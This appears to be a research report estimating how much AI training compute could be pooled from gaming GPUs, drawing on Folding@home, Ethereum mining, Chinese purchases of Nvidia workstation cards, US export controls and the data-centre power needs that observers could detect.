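Training runs over the internet have stayed small so far because it has been difficult to get owners to contribute their machines, not because hardware is lacking. With all 20 places filled, Covenant-72B used at least 160 B200s, or about 360 H100e in 16-bit arithmetic. Even the low estimate of what one project could obtain from gaming cards and older accelerators was 5,000 H100e. Epoch AI bases its estimate that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold on how much hardware Folding@home and Bitcoin attracted.

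## Volunteer computing, console clusters and cryptocurrency mining

Folding@home, a science project that runs on volunteers' PCs, and the cryptocurrency Ethereum both brought together far more gaming cards than any AI project has. They are the best available evidence on how many owners join such a pool, why they join and how long they stay.

### Folding@home's rise and fall

Folding@home began in 2000 and simulates how proteins fold and move. Unpaid volunteers install a program that does calculations in the background. Early in 2020 the project turned to the new coronavirus. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2020) reports that the project grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months. According to Nvidia, nearly 400,000 gamers joined within a couple of days.

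The project's public counter reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 12 April 2020. In *Over 2 exaflops!*, a thread on the project's forum, a volunteer recalled that the figure had been about 9 × 10^16 in late 2019. Some of the new hardware was idle. Another volunteer wrote that the servers were sending out at most 130,000 jobs an hour, too few even for 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

Volunteers then left, and by October 2025 the counter had fallen to 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the peak and less than a third of the level before the pandemic. In the thread *Historical TFLOPS stats*, a member of the same forum blames such declines on people moving on with their lives and receiving their first power bill. This is one person's opinion, but it sounds right. A card that draws 200 watts around the clock uses 480 kilowatt-hours in 100 days.

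### Why protein simulation splits into independent jobs

A protein moves at random between many shapes. Researchers can start thousands of short simulations from different shapes and combine the results into a map of how often the protein goes from each shape to the others. Simulations that run at the same time don't depend on each other's results. If a volunteer's PC drops out, the server gives its job to someone else. Folding@home's announcement of its peak, quoted in Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020), described this approach as "spreading longer calculations around the world in smaller chunks".

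Some of the work has to happen in order. To find how the coronavirus's spike protein opens, Zimmerman and colleagues first ran 22 rounds of 22 simulations each on Microsoft's cloud, using the results of each round to choose the starting shapes for the next. They then sent a varied set of shapes to the volunteers, whose PCs contacted the servers at the beginning and end of each job, tens of minutes to a few days apart.

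Training a model is almost entirely sequential, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Low-communication training makes machines exchange data less often but doesn't remove this dependence.

Each graphics processor in Folding@home sent far less data than those in the 47-card pipeline described earlier. Volunteers were returning about 6 terabytes of data an hour in April 2020, according to a post by the project's director that appears in TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined*. Even if all of it came from the 280,000 graphics processors that Zimmerman and colleagues counted at the peak, each sent an average of only about 6 kilobytes a second. Each RTX 4090 in the pipeline sent 150 megabytes a second, or 25,000 times as much.

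### Converting the peak into a training run

Epoch AI multiplies the peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s by 100 days and gets a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar in scale to the one that produced GPT-4. The multiplication is correct, but the peak figure overstates how much computing power the pool could have supplied for training.

Folding@home reports its computing power in "x86-equivalent" operations, the number an ordinary PC processor would need for the same calculation. A graphics card can do an exponential in one operation, but the project counts it as 20 because an ordinary processor needs about that many, as Folding@home's *FLOPS* explains. This roughly doubles the total. Shilov (2020), in *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*, puts the pool at 1.55 × 10^18 FLOP/s in x86 terms on 25 March 2020, but 7.7 × 10^17 in the cards' own operations. The lower figure is the right one to use for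 training, which consists mostly of multiplying and adding, where the two counts agree.

The counter also included every device that had returned a result in the past 50 days, even if it had since stopped contributing. Zimmerman and colleagues instead used a three-day window, though a PC that ran for only one evening in that window still counted in full. They counted about 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million processor cores, and put the peak at 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s in x86 terms.

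However, the project assumed a deliberately low speed for each card instead of measuring it. Zimmerman and colleagues multiplied the number of graphics processors by 1.672 teraFLOP/s, although a GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014, can reach 5 teraFLOP/s.

These are 32-bit operations, according to FAHBench, a speed test based on the project's software. Counting 32-bit operations is reasonable for gaming cards of the time, many of which had no matrix circuits. But it makes the famous comparison with supercomputers misleading, because the official supercomputer ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic. Summit, the fastest machine in that ranking in early 2020, scored about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Its more than 27,000 V100s had a combined 16-bit rating of 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so for training a model, Summit alone was faster on paper than all of Folding@home.

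Epoch AI's conversion assumes that every card does useful training work at the full speed shown on the counter. The same article assumes 30% utilisation for a large data centre, and Pluralis measured 20.5% in its 2026 training run over the internet.

With these corrections, 280,000 cards at 1.672 teraFLOP/s and 20.5% utilisation would complete about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days. If every card had been as fast as a GTX 980, the total would be 2.5 × 10^24. Epoch AI's figure is therefore about 8 to 25 times too high for the pool that existed in 2020. Reaching even the corrected range would have required volunteers to stay for 100 days and a way to split a model between cards with a few gigabytes of memory each.

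### The Air Force's PlayStation cluster

Folding@home had an earlier boom with the PlayStation 3, the games console Sony introduced in 2006. In September 2007, with the consoles' help, the project became the first computing system to sustain 10^15 FLOP/s. The console had an unusually fast processor for its price, and its OtherOS feature let owners install Linux.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory used that feature to build the Condor Cluster, completed in 2010. It combined 1,760 consoles with 168 graphics processors and 84 coordinating servers, and reached about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Six RTX 4090s have the same rating in 32-bit arithmetic. The laboratory used the cluster for work that is easy to divide into separate pieces, such as processing radar data and satellite images. It would have been poorly suited to training large models because each console had only 256 megabytes of main memory,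 enough for a model with 16 million weights at 16 bytes per weight.

Sony then dropped OtherOS. It left the feature out of the slimmer console it began selling in September 2009, and on 1 April 2010 it released an update that removed it from older consoles. Owners who refused the update could keep a cluster running, but could no longer buy new consoles to expand it. PS3GRID, another volunteer science project, lost its consoles because of the removal, and a later update ended Folding@home on the console. Owners sued Sony over the removal of OtherOS, and a US judge dismissed their case in 2011.

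The episode shows that a state can buy consumer hardware in bulk for serious work, but 1,760 consoles is a tiny share of the tens of millions sold. It also shows how much the maker's control of the software matters. A gaming GPU in a PC is more open than a console because its owner chooses the operating system. But Nvidia still writes the driver, and the Puro-2B team had to modify it so their cards could exchange data at a good speed.

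### How many cards mined Ethereum

Ethereum probably led to the largest pooling of gaming cards so far. From July 2015 until 15 September 2022, it paid people called miners to guess numbers. A miner's computer combined the latest list of transactions with a number and ran a calculation whose result was effectively random. If the result was low enough, the miner earned a reward; otherwise, the computer tried another number.

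A wrong guess by one mining card was no use to the others, so the cards only had to try different numbers. Each kept its own copy of the necessary data, which took up a few gigabytes. Most miners joined mining pools, whose servers sent out a short description of each new task and received the occasional good guess, so a slow internet connection was enough. Many miners connected each card through only one of a PCIe slot's 16 data lanes, which would seriously hamper AI training.

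The number of cards mining Ethereum can be estimated from their electricity use, as nobody counted them. McDonald (2021), in *Ethereum Emissions*, calculates that the network's power use peaked at 3.3 gigawatts on 13 May 2022, with a range of 2.3 to 4.6. In the benchmarks he collected from users, the median card drew 109 watts. Power supply losses bring this to 121 watts, and the rest of the computer, cooling and grid losses bring it to about 145. Dividing 3.3 gigawatts by 145 watts gives 23 million cards. His low and high assumptions give 19 and 25 million.

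Assuming a different card changes the estimate considerably. *Green NFTs* (2022) takes the AMD RX 590, a card from 2018, as typical for mining. It draws 163 watts, which reduces the estimate to 15 million cards. But it makes only 27 million guesses a second, and by McDonald's figures the network was making about 1.2 × 10^15 a second at its peak, which would take 43 million of these cards. The 43 million figure is too high, because by 2022 the typical card in McDonald's data was about twice as fast.

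A better check comes from Nanopool, a mining pool whose users often named their computers after the hardware inside. The roughly 6,000 computers that McDonald could identify averaged 400 million guesses a second each and typically drew as much power as six cards, which suggests about 67 million guesses a second per card. At that speed, the whole network would have needed 18 million cards.

About 20 million cards therefore seems a fair central estimate, though all these calculations depend on McDonald's figures for the network. Purpose-built machines also did some of the guessing, so the true number of gaming cards could be closer to 15 million.

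Sales records would have shown little of this. Nvidia reported $526 million in sales of cards it made specially for miners. McDonald estimates that these cards could make 2.8 × 10^13 guesses a second, about 2% of the peak. Miners must have bought most of their other cards as ordinary graphics cards.

### Who owned the cards

Most mining cards were in machines built for mining, not in gaming PCs. McDonald found that 31% of the computers on Nanopool were slow enough to contain just one card, but they supplied only 3% of the pool's guesses. Computers with around six cards or more supplied 74%. If the rest of the network was similar, about 600,000 of the 20 million cards were in single-card PCs and about 15 million were in machines built for mining.

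This does not show how many of those machines were in large farms. A machine with six cards could be in a garage or in a warehouse with thousands of others, and McDonald warns that operators of large farms are less likely to reveal their hardware. The best-documented large owner is Hut 8, a listed mining company that spent $30 million on graphics cards in 2021. McDonald estimates that it bought 20,000 to 60,000 cards, or 0.1% to 0.3% of the network.

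Payment kept miners in the pool for seven years, but the pool grew and shrank with the price of the currency. McDonald estimates that the network's power use averaged 1.1 gigawatts in 2018, fell to about 0.6 by March 2020 and rose to 3.3 two years later. China, which had been a major base for mining, banned it in May 2021 and banned cryptocurrency trading that September, but the power used for mining still reached its record the following spring. McDonald suspects that some large farms moved abroad.

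### After September 2022

Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022, and the owners of about 20 million graphics cards lost their main source of income from them. There seems to be no reliable count of where the cards went. Some miners switched to smaller currencies, but those paid far less in total and could not support all the cards. Many sold their cards, mostly to gamers. Some companies began renting out computing power. CoreWeave, now a major supplier of AI computing, began as an Ethereum miner, but it built its AI business on data-centre chips.

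The earlier estimate of 217 million boards already includes the surviving cards, so they should not be added to it. Cards bought for mining in 2021 are now five years old, so many have probably failed or gone out of use.

This was the best opportunity so far to gather gaming cards, since the owners had millions of them in racks and little use for them. No known AI project took it, perhaps because the rush for AI hardware began only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The cards were also poorly suited to AI work. In November 2021, 45% of the cards running HiveOS, a popular program for managing mining machines, came from AMD, whose gaming cards then had no matrix circuits. The most common AMD and Nvidia models each had 8 GB of memory. At 0.025 H100e per card, a low value but still generous for such a mix, 20 million cards come to 500,000 H100e, about half as much as all of Nvidia's data-centre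 chips provided in early 2023.

### How much money mining attracted

Bitcoin miners use chips that can do only Bitcoin's calculation, so their hardware can't train a model. But their spending shows how much money an open network with no central owner can attract. Epoch AI estimates that building the whole network would cost roughly $30 billion. It multiplies one mining company's stated cost, $30 million for 10^18 guesses a second, by the network's speed of about 9.4 × 10^20 guesses a second. The estimate uses an efficient company's prices, so the owners may have spent a different amount.

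A similar calculation for Ethereum gives a comparable sum. Hardware for the network's peak would have cost $22 billion at the price Hut 8 paid. Twenty million cards would have cost $13 billion at $650 each, the average price of an RX 590 in *Green NFTs*. Both prices date from a shortage, so the real total was probably lower.

Epoch AI notes that $30 billion would pay for a gigawatt data centre able to train a frontier model. But miners invested because the currency paid them back directly, often within a year or two when prices were high. An AI project would have to promise contributors a similar return from a model that does not exist yet. Covenant AI tried something similar by paying contributors through a blockchain, and it filled about 20 places.

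### Recruitment rates

Dividing the number of cards in each pool by today's estimated stock of 217 million gives a recruitment rate. The rate is rough because nobody knows the exact stock in 2020 or 2022, and some of the cards were in laptops or servers. The last column multiplies this rate by the computing power of working gaming cards with at least 16 GB of memory, about 3.1 million H100e in the central estimate.

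| Pool | Incentive | Cards | Share of stock | Same share today, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, spring 2020 | Goodwill in an emergency | 280,000 | 0.13% | 4,000 |
| Folding@home, October 2025 | Goodwill | about 8,000 | 0.004% | 100 |
| Ethereum, PCs with one card, 2022 | Pay | 600,000 | 0.3% | 9,000 |
| Ethereum, all cards, 2022 | Pay | 20 million | 9% | 290,000 |

The 2025 figure for Folding@home assumes the same speed per card as in 2020. Other volunteer projects are no larger than Folding@home. GPUGRID, which simulates molecules on graphics cards, had about 1,750 active computers in 2026, according to its *View breakdown by BOINC version*. Rosetta@home, another protein project, has had 4.5 million computers since 2005, and about 23,000 are still active.

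Comparing the two rows for Ethereum suggests that payment attracted only about one card in 350 from people who had a single card in their PC, roughly twice the share volunteered in the spring of 2020. The much larger total came from people who bought cards to mine. Nanopool was only one pool, and gamers may have preferred others, so the single-card share could be a few times higher, but it would still be far below 9%.

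AI networks have so far recruited much less than either. insideHPC's *AI Data Center Workaround?*, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* article of February 2025, reports that start-ups linking idle chips had connected only a few hundred. Later that year Node0 had 1,700 cards, fewer than one in 100,000 of the stock.

The earlier central case assumed that one project could use 1% of the usable gaming cards. These rates suggest that 0.1% to 0.3% is a better central range for this route, because no volunteer or payment scheme has persuaded 1% of existing owners to lend their cards. Ethereum mining is a precedent for the high case of 10%, but those cards belonged to a huge number of separate owners, and no single project could direct how they were used.

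A repeat of the 2020 wave would still supply more computing power now because cards have improved. At 20.5% utilisation, 4,000 H100e would complete about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and 9,000 would complete about 1.5 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold. Either total would require training one model across tens of thousands of homes for more than three months, which nobody has come close to doing. Such a pool would be much better suited to generating text for reinforcement learning.

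Anyone who wanted 1% of the usable cards for a project would have to buy about 350,000 of them, 6 to 17 times as many as Hut 8 bought during a shortage. At $1,000 each, they would cost $350 million, which a large company or a state could afford. The buyer would also need somewhere to house and power the cards, which a project that runs on volunteers' PCs does not.

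## Reports from China: gaming cards in AI data centres

Chinese technology companies have data centres but too few AI chips, and in 2026 they bought graphics cards in bulk to help make up the shortage. This is the main current example of co-located pooling. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed people in the industry, who say more about how many cards the companies bought than about how they used them.

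### The million cards

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards. A workstation card is a graphics card for professional desktop computers, usually with more memory than the gaming version. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs* describes the figure as one year's purchases, while UDN's longer summary, *FT：陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口*, gives it as the total for 2026 so far.

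Most of the cards were RTX Pro 6000D and RTX Pro 5000 workstation cards or RTX 5090 gaming cards. Neither summary gives the number of each model, so the share of gaming cards could be small or large.

The count comes from industry insiders whom the summaries do not name. In its statement to the newspaper, Nvidia complained about American and Chinese trade restrictions but did not address the number. Still, a million cards is believable, because it is only about 2% of the 49 million graphics boards that makers ship in a year. It would also help explain why the RTX 5090, which launched at $1,999, had almost disappeared from shops and cost at least $7,199 from the few resellers that Tom's Hardware found.

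The companies had reason to buy because domestic AI chips were scarce. According to UDN, China's supply was on course to reach 3.5 million in 2026, more than double the year before, but demand was well over 5 million. Buyers also like Nvidia's cards because most Chinese companies wrote their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and find Huawei's alternative harder to use.

The work the Financial Times mentioned is prefill, the first stage of answering a user, in which a model processes the whole prompt in one pass. The model then generates its answer one token at a time. Prefill handles many tokens at once, so it depends mainly on calculating speed, while generation depends more on memory speed. A company can therefore use graphics cards for prefill and chips with faster memory for generation. The insiders described prefill as simpler work that the cards could manage, although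 Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, outperforms them at most tasks.

People in the trade revealed these purchases, which a sales total would hardly have shown. This gives some support to Scher and Thiergart's view that whistleblowers would expose large-scale pooling. But it is a weak test, because much of the buying was apparently legal and the buyers had less reason to hide it than a state breaking a treaty would.

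### From gaming card to server card

Gaming cards fit badly into servers because they are thick and their fans push hot air sideways into the case. This design works in a roomy PC but not in a server with eight cards side by side. IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops recondition gaming cards by giving them more memory or a different shape. The modified cards are usually slimmer, with a fan that blows air out of the back of the machine. The processor stays the same, so the cards calculate no faster, but a model fits on fewer cards when each has more memory.

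Nobody has published a count of converted cards, and the figure of thousands a day mentioned in the hardware press is an outlet's guess. Nvidia's licence for its gaming driver forbids use in data centres. IAPS lists this among the practical problems, along with limited access to support and repairs, but considers these problems manageable with enough engineering effort.

Some cards have also left data centres. *China's AI data centers resort to reselling graphics cards* (Liang and Chen, April 2025) described the RTX 4090 as a lifeline for Chinese operators. If operators resell cards when business is poor, adding up purchases over several years overstates how many cards are in data centres at any one time.

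Nvidia now makes a card that needs no such conversion. The RTX Pro 5500, announced in September 2026, has the same number of working processor cores as the RTX 5090 but 84 GB of memory instead of 32, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. Its memory chips sit on both sides of the board, and Nvidia designed it for rack-mounted workstations. Holding the 70-billion-weight model during training takes 47 RTX 4090s but would take 14 of these cards, the same number as with H100s. The links between the cards are much slower than those between H100s.

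### What US export rules allow

The American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP, which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each input number. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge, adopted this measure in October 2023 in place of a limit on the speed of links between chips, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Without the density measure, a maker could sell several small chips that each stayed below the TPP limit but together did the work of a large one.

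A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Exporters have to notify BIS before selling some chips that fall below these limits.

The rules are looser for chips that are not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". These need a licence only if their TPP reaches 4,800, regardless of density. Even then, BIS can allow the sale under a special exception, which is why IAPS describes Chinese access to the best gaming cards as partial. The TPP values below are based on the 16-bit ratings given earlier, except those for the last two cards, which are based on reports that the cards comply with the rules.

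| Card | TPP | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | Needs a US licence or exception |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | Needs a US licence or exception |
| RTX 5090D V2 | Presumably below 4,800 | US rules allow it, but China reportedly bans its import |
| RTX Pro 5500 | Presumably below 4,800 | US rules allow it, but Beijing may not approve bulk purchases |

Both summaries call the million cards compliant with US controls, but the RTX 5090 is well over the limit, and CGTN (2025) described it as a gaming chip that the United States bans for use in China. The Financial Times may have meant the slower versions that Nvidia makes for China, or some of the cards may have entered without permission. The RTX 4090 also appears to be still restricted, since Nvidia complained in its statement that the controls cover gaming products almost five years old.

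The RTX Pro 5500 has as many cores as the RTX 5090, so it must do matrix arithmetic more slowly to stay below the 4,800 threshold. Its memory is also slower, at 1,398 GB per second compared with the RTX 5090's 1,792. The slower memory may be a response to the Commerce Department's April 2025 restriction of the H20, a data-centre chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules.

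The chip in the RTX 5090 measures about 750 square millimetres. If Nvidia slowed it to a TPP just below 4,800, its density would be 6.4, which is over the limit for data-centre chips. Because of the exemption for desktop chips, Nvidia would need a licence to sell the chip in China for data centres but not for desktops. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips*, which summarises a report by The Information, says Nvidia had been developing a server rack for 256 RTX Pro 5500s but has put the project on hold while it waits for guidance from both governments. Nvidia would find it hard to argue that a card sold in such a rack was not for data centres.

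The newest American rule deals with rented computing power. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that Chinese companies could previously rent restricted chips in other countries. In November 2026, BIS began to require a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is the computing power of about 750 H100s, as calculated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule applies to chips that already exceed the limits, so it does not restrict the RTX Pro 5500. The rule probably makes the card more attractive, because Chinese companies have lost an alternative.

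Chinese buyers have also lost the H200, a data-centre chip that calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. By May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia shipped only limited numbers and has since stopped shipping them.

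### China's own restrictions

Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and has tried several times to keep Nvidia's cards out. In September 2025, China's internet regulator told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the cards.

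Chinese customs reportedly added the RTX 5090D V2 to its list of banned goods on 15 May 2026, while Nvidia's chief executive was in the country with President Trump. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* attributes this to the Financial Times, which cited a document and two people with knowledge of the matter. The card has less memory and lower bandwidth than the RTX 5090. Nvidia designed it for Chinese gamers and 3D artists, but AI developers were buying it too.

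These restrictions evidently did not stop the trade. The RTX Pro 6000D was one of the three main models in the million-card report, a year after the regulator told companies to cancel their orders. The instruction may have lapsed, or it may never have applied to every buyer. Beijing also seems undecided about the RTX Pro 5500. An executive at a large Chinese technology company told the Financial Times that regulators were asking companies whether they really needed the card, and said that companies did need it.

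### A million cards in H100-equivalents

The unknown mix of models makes the conversion uncertain. So does the choice between 16-bit and 32-bit totals, because Nvidia's gaming cards train at half speed with 32-bit totals. The RTX Pro 5000 has 110 core clusters and the RTX 5090 has 170, so at the same clock speed the RTX Pro 5000 would have 65% of the RTX 5090's rating. The RTX Pro 6000D has 156, which at full speed would put its TPP over the export limit of 4,800, so the table rates it at that limit.

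| Card | H100e if 32-bit totals halve the speed | H100e at full speed | A million cards, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX Pro 5000 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 140,000–270,000 |
| RTX Pro 6000D | 0.15 | 0.30 | 150,000–300,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 210,000–420,000 |

The RTX 5090's lower rating is the right one for training. Nvidia has usually let its workstation cards run at full speed with 32-bit totals, but it may have slowed the Chinese versions. The range for training is therefore 140,000 to 300,000 H100e, and 200,000 seems a fair central value.

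The million cards provide more than six times the computing power of the gaming cards in the earlier central estimate for a single project, which was 31,000 H100e. The comparison is loose, because several companies shared the cards and many were workstation models, which the estimate did not cover. But it shows that buying new cards can gather far more computing power than any appeal to existing owners has.

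This is still less computing power than China appears to have obtained from smuggled data-centre chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations describe almost 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI adjusts this figure for false claims and for cases that never came to light, then combines the result with a separate estimate based on sellers inside China. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected.

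The million cards come to about 30% of that median. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, which ignores the penalty for 32-bit totals. By that measure, the cards would equal 270,000 to 420,000 H100e, or roughly 40% to 65% of the median. The median also covers a longer period than the year or so in which the companies bought the cards. Epoch AI's median for smuggling in 2025 alone is 480,000 H100e.

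Per H100e of computing power, smuggled H100s and B200s are more useful for training than gaming cards, which lack fast links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips were about a third of China's computing power, which would put the total at about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. The million gaming cards would have added about a tenth to that.

### A forecast from 2024

IAPS studied what would happen if Chinese buyers tried to collect as many gaming cards as they could. The study appears to date from 2024, since it discusses a pending budget request for fiscal year 2025 and treats GPT-5 as a future model. IAPS simulated purchases up to 2035 in three scenarios. In the baseline, the buyers import cards legally and avoid provoking stricter controls. In the second, they invest far more and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considered this implausible because imports on that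 scale would probably lead the United States to respond. In the third, better enforcement limits legal imports and pushes some of the buying into illegal trade.

In the simulations, the stockpile reached hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut that to about a third. IAPS estimated the speed penalty separately, from published research and interviews with experts in distributed computing. It expected the lead of data-centre chips to grow from threefold in 2025 to about fivefold by 2035. The whole stockpile would provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's domestically made AI chips.

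If the million-card report is right, buying has gone faster than IAPS expected, although the report's count includes workstation cards. The United States has so far taken no action against these cards. After the November rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the right chip restrictions were in place. World Journal's *中企傳改搶Nvidia桌上型電腦晶片訓練AI 下單逾1,000萬顆* points out that US policy could change if members of Congress come to see the RTX Pro 5500 as a way around the controls.

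The comparison with domestic chips has held up well. If the 3.5 million domestic chips expected in 2026 only matched Cambricon's Siyuan 590, at 0.35 H100e each in 16-bit arithmetic, they would provide 1.2 million H100e. The million gaming cards would provide about a sixth of that. The real share is probably lower, because many of the domestic chips are faster Huawei models.

IAPS underestimated the price of computing power from gaming cards. It calculated that the best ones gave three to six times as much rated performance per dollar as data-centre chips. Chinese buyers pay about $11,400 for an RTX Pro 5500, which works out to $38,000 to $76,000 for the equivalent of one H100, while an H100 itself costs about $25,000. They are paying extra for hardware they can get legally.

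The speed gap also looks wider than the forecast. In 16-bit arithmetic, a B200 is worth about 2.25 H100e and an RTX 5090 0.21. On paper, the B200 is therefore about eleven times as fast when totals are kept in 32 bits, and more than five times as fast when they are kept in 16.

In its study, IAPS noted that chip makers normally want gaming cards to be poor at AI work so that companies buy more expensive products, but that this could reverse if such cards became the only way to sell into China's AI market. Nvidia's data-centre sales there have since collapsed, and the company has produced an 84 GB card that complies with the export rules and started work on a rack for it. This is a reason for some caution about forecasts that assume desktop cards will remain badly suited to data centres.

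### Orders for the RTX Pro 5500

Chinese companies want far more of these new cards than they are likely to receive. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent alone ordered more than 3 million, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The Indian Express' fuller version of that report, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, puts all Chinese orders above 6 million. Stockton's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* summarises a Bloomberg report that is more pessimistic about deliveries.

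| Original report, all from 2026 | Orders from China | Expected supply |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, October, via UDN | Over 2 million | First shipments at the end of 2026 at the earliest |
| Reuters, October, via The Indian Express | Over 6 million | At most 3 million worldwide in 2027 |
| Bloomberg, November, via Stockton | $70 billion, or about 6.4 million cards | Several thousand by the end of 2026 and 700,000 by the end of 2027 |
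| The Information, December, via Korea JoongAng Daily | Over 10 million | 6 million over one to two years |

The order figures probably exaggerate what the companies need. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they ordered. A buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has good reason to order ten times what it needs. The figures may also count some orders twice, if companies and their server suppliers both placed them.

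Deliveries are a better guide. The 700,000 cards in Bloomberg's report would provide 105,000 to 210,000 H100e by the end of 2027, about the same as the million cards bought in 2026. Six million cards would provide 0.9 to 1.8 million H100e, which is 45% to 90% of the roughly 2 million that China had at the end of 2025.

These purchases are much easier to trace than purchases of gaming cards from shops, because Nvidia makes all the cards and deals with a fairly small number of large buyers and partners. Some buyers are listed companies that publish their contracts. Tansun Technology, a financial software and computing company listed in Shenzhen, disclosed in October that it had agreed to buy 20,000 RTX Pro 5500s, with the computing power of 3,000 to 6,000 H100e. The cards are untracked mainly because existing schemes' definitions of AI chips exclude them.

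### Training or running models

No large model is publicly known to have been trained on gaming or workstation cards in China. Reuters' three sources said companies wanted the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference, which means running trained models. CGTN also described the RTX Pro 6000D as mainly an inference chip, and the Financial Times mentioned prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the prompt.

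The Information is the only outlet to report training on these cards. Liu's *Nvidia’s Desktop Chips Become China’s Fallback for AI Training* cites three people with direct knowledge who said ByteDance and other companies had found they could train models by connecting many desktop chips. Korea JoongAng Daily adds that these were early tests and that the cards could pretrain small models. Neither account gives model sizes, the number of cards or their utilisation.

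The timing also suggests that the tests were small. Nvidia had told customers to expect early samples of the RTX Pro 5500 in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027, so ByteDance is very unlikely to have connected large numbers of these cards by the start of December. It may have tested a few samples, or used older cards such as the RTX Pro 6000D, which The Indian Express says has similar performance.

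China's leading developers are training their main models on other hardware. Alibaba said in November that it was training its next generation of Qwen models on chips it had designed, and DeepSeek is reportedly preparing its next model with Huawei. Korea JoongAng Daily also reports that companies using the RTX Pro 5500 have asked server makers to improve its performance, which suggests the card alone is not good enough for training.

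Even if no large model is known, that does not prove that nobody could train one. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would take about 10,000 to 19,000 RTX Pro 5500s. IAPS expected a stockpile of gaming cards to be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly, and the cards already bought would in theory be more than enough. But a company that owns both gaming cards and proper AI chips would do better to run finished models on the cards and keep the AI chips for training. The cards would still add to China's training capacity, because they would free up chips with fast links.

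## Power, heat and buildings: what outside observers could see

Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, so a cluster that draws 10 megawatts has to shed about 10 megawatts of heat. Gaming cards and older accelerators do less arithmetic per unit of electricity than an H100, so the same training run needs more power and cooling on them. Outside observers could therefore still detect hardware missing from the chip records by the power use and heat of the site that houses it, if the hardware is all at one site and they can tell what the site is.

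### Power for one training run

A run of 10^25 FLOP, the size of the EU's threshold, needs about 2,900 H100s or 17,500 RTX 4090s to finish in 100 days at 40% utilisation, as calculated earlier. Besides these chips, the site also has to power the processors, memory and fans in each server, the network switches and the cooling plant.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists 1,275 watts for the H100 and 812.5 for the A100, including each chip's share of its server, and adds 14% for the site's other computing equipment. For the V100 and RTX 4090, the calculation below multiplies Nvidia's ratings for the bare cards, 300 and 450 watts, by 1.74. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses that factor to cover servers and other equipment when a chip has no server figure of its own. The *Methodology* then adds 20% for cooling and electrical losses at the largest cloud companies and 40% elsewhere.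 The table uses 40%.

| Chip | Chips for 10^25 FLOP in 100 days | Watts, chip alone | Watts with server and network | Site power | Relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2,900 | 700 | 1,450 | 6 MW | 1.0 |
| A100 | 9,300 | 400 | 930 | 12 MW | 2.0 |
| V100 | 23,000 | 300 | 520 | 17 MW | 2.8 |
| RTX 4090 | 17,500 | 450 | 780 | 19 MW | 3.2 |

These figures are the power and cooling capacity that a builder would have to install, and actual consumption is lower. Epoch AI surveys 99 AI data centres and estimates that they draw 60–80% of capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. At that rate, the RTX 4090 site would draw an average of 12 to 15 MW and the H100 site 4 to 5 MW.

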